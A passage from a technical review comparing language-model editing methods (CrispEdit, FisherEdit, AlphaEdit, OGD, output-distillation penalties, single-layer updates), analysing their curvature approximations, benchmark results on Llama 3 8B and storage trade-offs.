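OGD clearly reduced forgetting, but on the first two benchmarks it still scored 14 to 17 points lower than training on all tasks together. It also worked less well with large learning rates, as expected from the second-order error.

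### CrispEdit and FisherEdit

Two recent editors for language models replace the saved gradients with a summary of how sensitive the predictions are to each part of the weights. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, start from a constrained problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal L_{\text{edit}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n d_j(\theta) \le \varepsilon.$$

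The loss $\mathcal L_{\text{edit}}$ is low when the model gives the new answers, and $d_j$ measures how much the model has changed on sample $j$ of ordinary text. For $d_j$ they use a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the linear part of the change in the loss. With the usual language-model loss, it equals the KL divergence between the original and the new next-token distributions. For small updates, the average is approximately

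$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top G\,\Delta, \qquad G = \frac1n\sum_j J_j^\top H_j J_j.$$

The matrix $J_j$ contains the derivatives of all the model's output scores with respect to all the weights, and $H_j$ accounts for how those scores affect the probabilities. The directions in which $G$ has zero curvature are essentially those that OGD would allow if it saved the gradient of every output.

For five down-projections, $G$ would have 294 million rows. CrispEdit therefore uses K-FAC, an approximation that gives each layer its own matrix and drops the terms between layers. Within a layer, K-FAC uses the second-moment matrix of the inputs and a similar matrix for how strongly the loss responds to each direction of the layer's output. If these matrices have eigenvalues $a_i$ and $s_j$, the part of an update that maps input direction $i$ to output direction $j$ has curvature $a_is_j$. CrispEdit removes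 the parts with the highest curvature until the removed parts account for a set share of the total curvature, 70% or 90% in the main batch experiments. AlphaEdit uses only $a_i$, so it can't take advantage of output directions that have little effect on the later layers.

FisherEdit, the method of Yang and colleagues, minimizes

$$\|DK_1 - R\|^2 + \|DK_p\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}D_{ij}^2,$$

where $R$ is the gap to the desired values and $F_{ij}$ is the average squared derivative of the loss with respect to one weight, measured on 1,000 MMLU questions. The penalty approximates the same KL divergence but keeps only the diagonal of $G$. It makes changes to important weights more expensive without ruling any out.

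### What the approximations leave out

Suppose the updates to $L$ layers change an output by $a_1, \dots, a_L$ to first order. The full quadratic cost is proportional to $(a_1 + \dots + a_L)^2$, but an approximation without terms between layers uses $a_1^2 + \dots + a_L^2$. For the original updates in the two-layer example, the approximation gives 0.13 instead of 0.25. The full quadratic cost is at most $L$ times the approximate one, so with five edited layers the approximation underestimates it by at most a factor of five.

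That limit applies only to the quadratic cost. Even the full matrix $G$ uses only first derivatives of the outputs, so it misses the interaction $D^2D^1x$. CrispEdit's printed algorithm doesn't compute the actual KL divergence during editing, so it wouldn't detect the interaction either.

K-FAC also multiplies two averages where the exact calculation averages a product. Suppose 1% of prompts have an input energy of 100 and an output sensitivity of 100 along some pair of directions, and the other prompts have zero for both. The true average of the product is 100, but K-FAC gives $1 \times 1 = 1$. Rare prompts with strong effects can therefore get far too little protection.

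FisherEdit's diagonal matrix loses more information. For a stored input $(1,1)$, the update $(1,-1)$ leaves the output unchanged and the update $(1,1)$ changes it by 2, but the matrix penalizes both equally, while a null-space projector distinguishes them. FisherEdit also squares gradients of the loss, which are small for answers the model already gets right. If the model chooses correctly between two answers with 99% confidence, that question contributes about a hundredth as much to FisherEdit's matrix as to the exact Fisher matrix. Farajtabar and colleagues chose gradients of the outputs over those of the loss for a similar reason.

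### CrispEdit's results

Ikram and colleagues first compared projectors on an image classifier small enough to calculate the exact curvature. The network learned to classify handwritten digits and then images of clothing. The exact curvature gave the best trade-off between the two tasks. K-FAC came reasonably close, so ignoring the terms between layers did little harm in this network. Adam-NSCL's activation-based projector did worse.

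They then made 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct and had a language model grade the edited model's generated answers. The comparison includes LocBF-FT, which fine-tunes a single layer without a projector. "Template" means that the prompt asked the model to answer the question, and "bare" means that it contained only the question. IFEval tests instruction following:

| Edits and method | Correct, template | Correct, bare | IFEval | GSM8K |
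|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | | | 69.3% | 73.5% |
| **ZsRE:** AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 48.1% | 47.7% | 45.5% |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 57.4% | 67.9% | 76.0% |
| CrispEdit, sequential | 71.1% | 72.8% | 70.2% | 74.0% |
| LocBF-FT | 69.5% | 25.2% | 70.1% | 75.5% |
| **Counterfact:** AlphaEdit | 74.9% | 50.5% | 32.9% | 37.5% |
| CrispEdit | 79.4% | 38.4% | 67.5% | 76.5% |
| CrispEdit, sequential | 66.5% | 39.1% | 68.5% | 73.0% |
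| LocBF-FT | 61.1% | 10.9% | 65.0% | 74.0% |
| **WikiBigEdit:** AlphaEdit | 72.9% | 73.9% | 61.6% | 58.0% |
| CrispEdit | 77.0% | 28.4% | 70.5% | 74.0% |
| CrispEdit, sequential | 66.7% | 40.8% | 68.8% | 73.0% |
| LocBF-FT | 50.4% | 16.7% | 73.2% | 73.5% |

CrispEdit preserved general ability far better than AlphaEdit. Each general test used 200 examples, so differences of a few points mean little, but AlphaEdit lost 15 to 36 points on GSM8K. The paper's claim that CrispEdit consistently leads in editing is too strong. AlphaEdit scored higher on bare questions from Counterfact and, by a wide margin, on those from WikiBigEdit. The sequential version of CrispEdit, the closer match to AlphaEdit, also scored lower than AlphaEdit on both datasets when the prompt included the template.

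The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the curvature projector, because CrispEdit fine-tunes layers 19 to 23 directly on the new answers, whereas AlphaEdit normally edits layers 4 to 8 and works towards an intermediate target. Adam-NSCL is closer in design, since it also combines fine-tuning with a projector. On ZsRE it got only 16.6% of the edits right with the template, and its GSM8K score fell to 39.5%. CrispEdit also preserved general ability well with as few as 100 text samples, while fine-tuning without its projector seriously damaged it.

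Ikram and colleagues also prove that, for one layer, the exact null space of the stored inputs lies inside the null space of $G$. They think this explains why AlphaEdit performs worse. But the proof concerns exact null spaces, and AlphaEdit's default projector blocks so few directions that its worse performance can hardly come from being too restrictive.

CrispEdit may also share NSPO's problem with Adam, since its printed algorithm projects the gradient before the weight update and its listed optimizer is Adam.

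### FisherEdit's results

After 1,000 Counterfact edits, FisherEdit had a higher average score than AlphaEdit on all three main models, by 1.1 to 2.4 points. The gain came mostly from reworded prompts. Over three random seeds on Llama 3, FisherEdit scored 92.68% on those prompts and AlphaEdit 90.17%. Specificity was nearly the same (73.91% and 73.75%), so the 2.4-point specificity advantage in the single Llama run is not reliable evidence of better protection.

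The evidence is better for general ability. FisherEdit's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000, while AlphaEdit's rose more. AlphaEdit's scores on programming problems and graduate-level science questions also fell noticeably more.

FisherEdit needed 18 minutes of preparation, compared with 10.8 hours for AlphaEdit, partly because it used 1,000 examples instead of 100,000. Its importance estimates stayed fairly accurate during editing, as new estimates made after 1,000 edits had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.90 with the old ones.

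A measurement on Olmo 3 shows the limits of treating weights separately. At layer 4, the first edited layer, FisherEdit moved the hidden states of neighboring prompts clearly less than AlphaEdit did. By layer 8 its advantage was much smaller, which Yang and colleagues attribute to changes arriving from the earlier edited layers. They didn't compare FisherEdit with CrispEdit.

### Penalizing changes in the predictions

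Instead of approximating the KL divergence, training can compute it on protected prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and add it to the new task's loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\mu}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x_j)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_j)\big).$$

This is a form of distillation, in which a model learns to imitate recorded outputs, in this case those of its own earlier version. *Replay* instead mixes stored examples and their correct answers into the new training data. Distillation penalizes any change in the predictions, while replay penalizes only wrong answers, so distillation is better suited to preserving the original behavior, including its mistakes.

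Both methods run the whole updated network, so their losses include every leak, the drift between layers, all interactions, and the effects of attention and normalization. In the two-layer example, an output penalty would measure the full change of 1.1. It would also reveal a forgotten bias or a missing token position, as long as the mistake affects the predictions on the sampled prompts.

Even on those prompts, a penalty doesn't guarantee that nothing changes. The KL divergence has zero slope at the original weights, so any nonzero slope in the new task's loss moves the weights at least a little. If the new loss has slope $-g$ along some direction and the penalty grows as $\tfrac12\mu c\,\Delta^2$, training settles after a movement of $\Delta = g/(\mu c)$, so doubling $\mu$ only halves the movement.

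The penalty guarantees nothing for prompts outside the sample. In the earlier ReLU example, a penalty on the input $(1, 0)$ would miss the silent unit, just as a projector does. But if the sample also included $(1, 0.1)$, the penalty would detect the full change of 1, whereas AlphaEdit's threshold would still ignore that input's small second component. The sample can just as easily include paraphrases, edited sentences placed before protected ones, and full replies.

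The main drawback is the extra computation and storage. Ikram and colleagues avoid using a penalty because training would have to keep returning to the protected sample, which is usually much larger than the set of edits. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, saving the full next-token distributions for 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each takes about 26 GB in a 16-bit format, so it may be easier to keep the original model loaded. Kong and colleagues point out that replay can leave the training data unbalanced between old and new tasks. Privacy rules may also forbid keeping the old data.

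An editor that computes its update in one step can use the KL divergence as a check instead. If the average or largest divergence on the protected prompts exceeds a limit, the editor shrinks the update and measures again. For small updates, halving the size typically cuts the divergence to about a quarter, but it also weakens the edit. This check detects the interactions that CrispEdit and FisherEdit leave out, at least on the prompts it covers.

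### Updating only one layer

Freezing every layer but one prevents upstream drift. For a fixed prompt, the updated layer always receives the same inputs, so its stored inputs and history keys never become outdated. An exact null space at that layer then preserves the whole network's output on the stored prompts. With an approximate null space, the update still changes the layer's output on those prompts, and the frozen layers that follow can amplify the change.

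Editing only one layer leaves less room for new facts. That layer has to make the whole change, which usually requires a larger update and so risks a larger leak. LocBF-FT kept general scores close to those of the unedited model but answered far fewer bare questions correctly than CrispEdit did. LocBF-FT's editing scores fell further when Ikram and colleagues raised the number of ZsRE edits to 10,000, which they attribute to the limited capacity of a single layer.

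### Comparing the remedies

The storage figures below are for the five down-projections of Llama 3 8B in a 16-bit format:

| Remedy | What it limits | Storage | Main computation | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projector at each layer | Change in each layer's output on stored inputs | 2.1 GB | One decomposition per layer | Blocks whole input directions |
| OGD | First-order change in stored outputs | 0.59 GB per output | One gradient per output, then a projection at every step | Blocks one direction in weight space per output |
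| CrispEdit | Estimated change in predictions, layer by layer | About 2.5 GB | Gradients on sample text and two decompositions per layer | Blocks sensitive pairs of input and output directions |
| FisherEdit | Estimated change in predictions, weight by weight | 0.59 GB | Gradients on sample questions | Discourages changes to important weights |
| Output penalty | Measured change in predictions | Prompts, plus saved outputs or the original model | Protected prompts throughout training | Trades new learning against preservation |
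| Projector at one layer, others frozen | Change in that layer's output on stored inputs | 0.41 GB | One decomposition | Leaves the least room for new facts |

They also repair different premises of the layer-by-layer argument:

| Remedy | Premise it no longer needs | Remaining problems |
|---|---|---|
| OGD | That each layer's inputs stay fixed, for small updates | Large updates, outdated gradients, new prompts |
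| CrispEdit | That input energy alone shows which changes are safe | Interactions between layers, rare sensitive prompts, new prompts |
| FisherEdit | The same as CrispEdit | Combined effects of several weights, new prompts |
| Output penalty | That the record includes every token position and the constraint covers every parameter | Small changes on sampled prompts, unlimited changes on others |
| Projector at one layer, others frozen | That earlier layers' updates are exact | The layer's own leak, amplification by later layers, new prompts |

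Some of these remedies work well together. For a small number of edits, one could update a single layer with a projector and then check the KL divergence on paraphrases and generated replies. For larger jobs that need several layers, CrispEdit's projector could limit most of the damage with little compute, and an output penalty on a few hundred important prompts could cover the interactions it misses.
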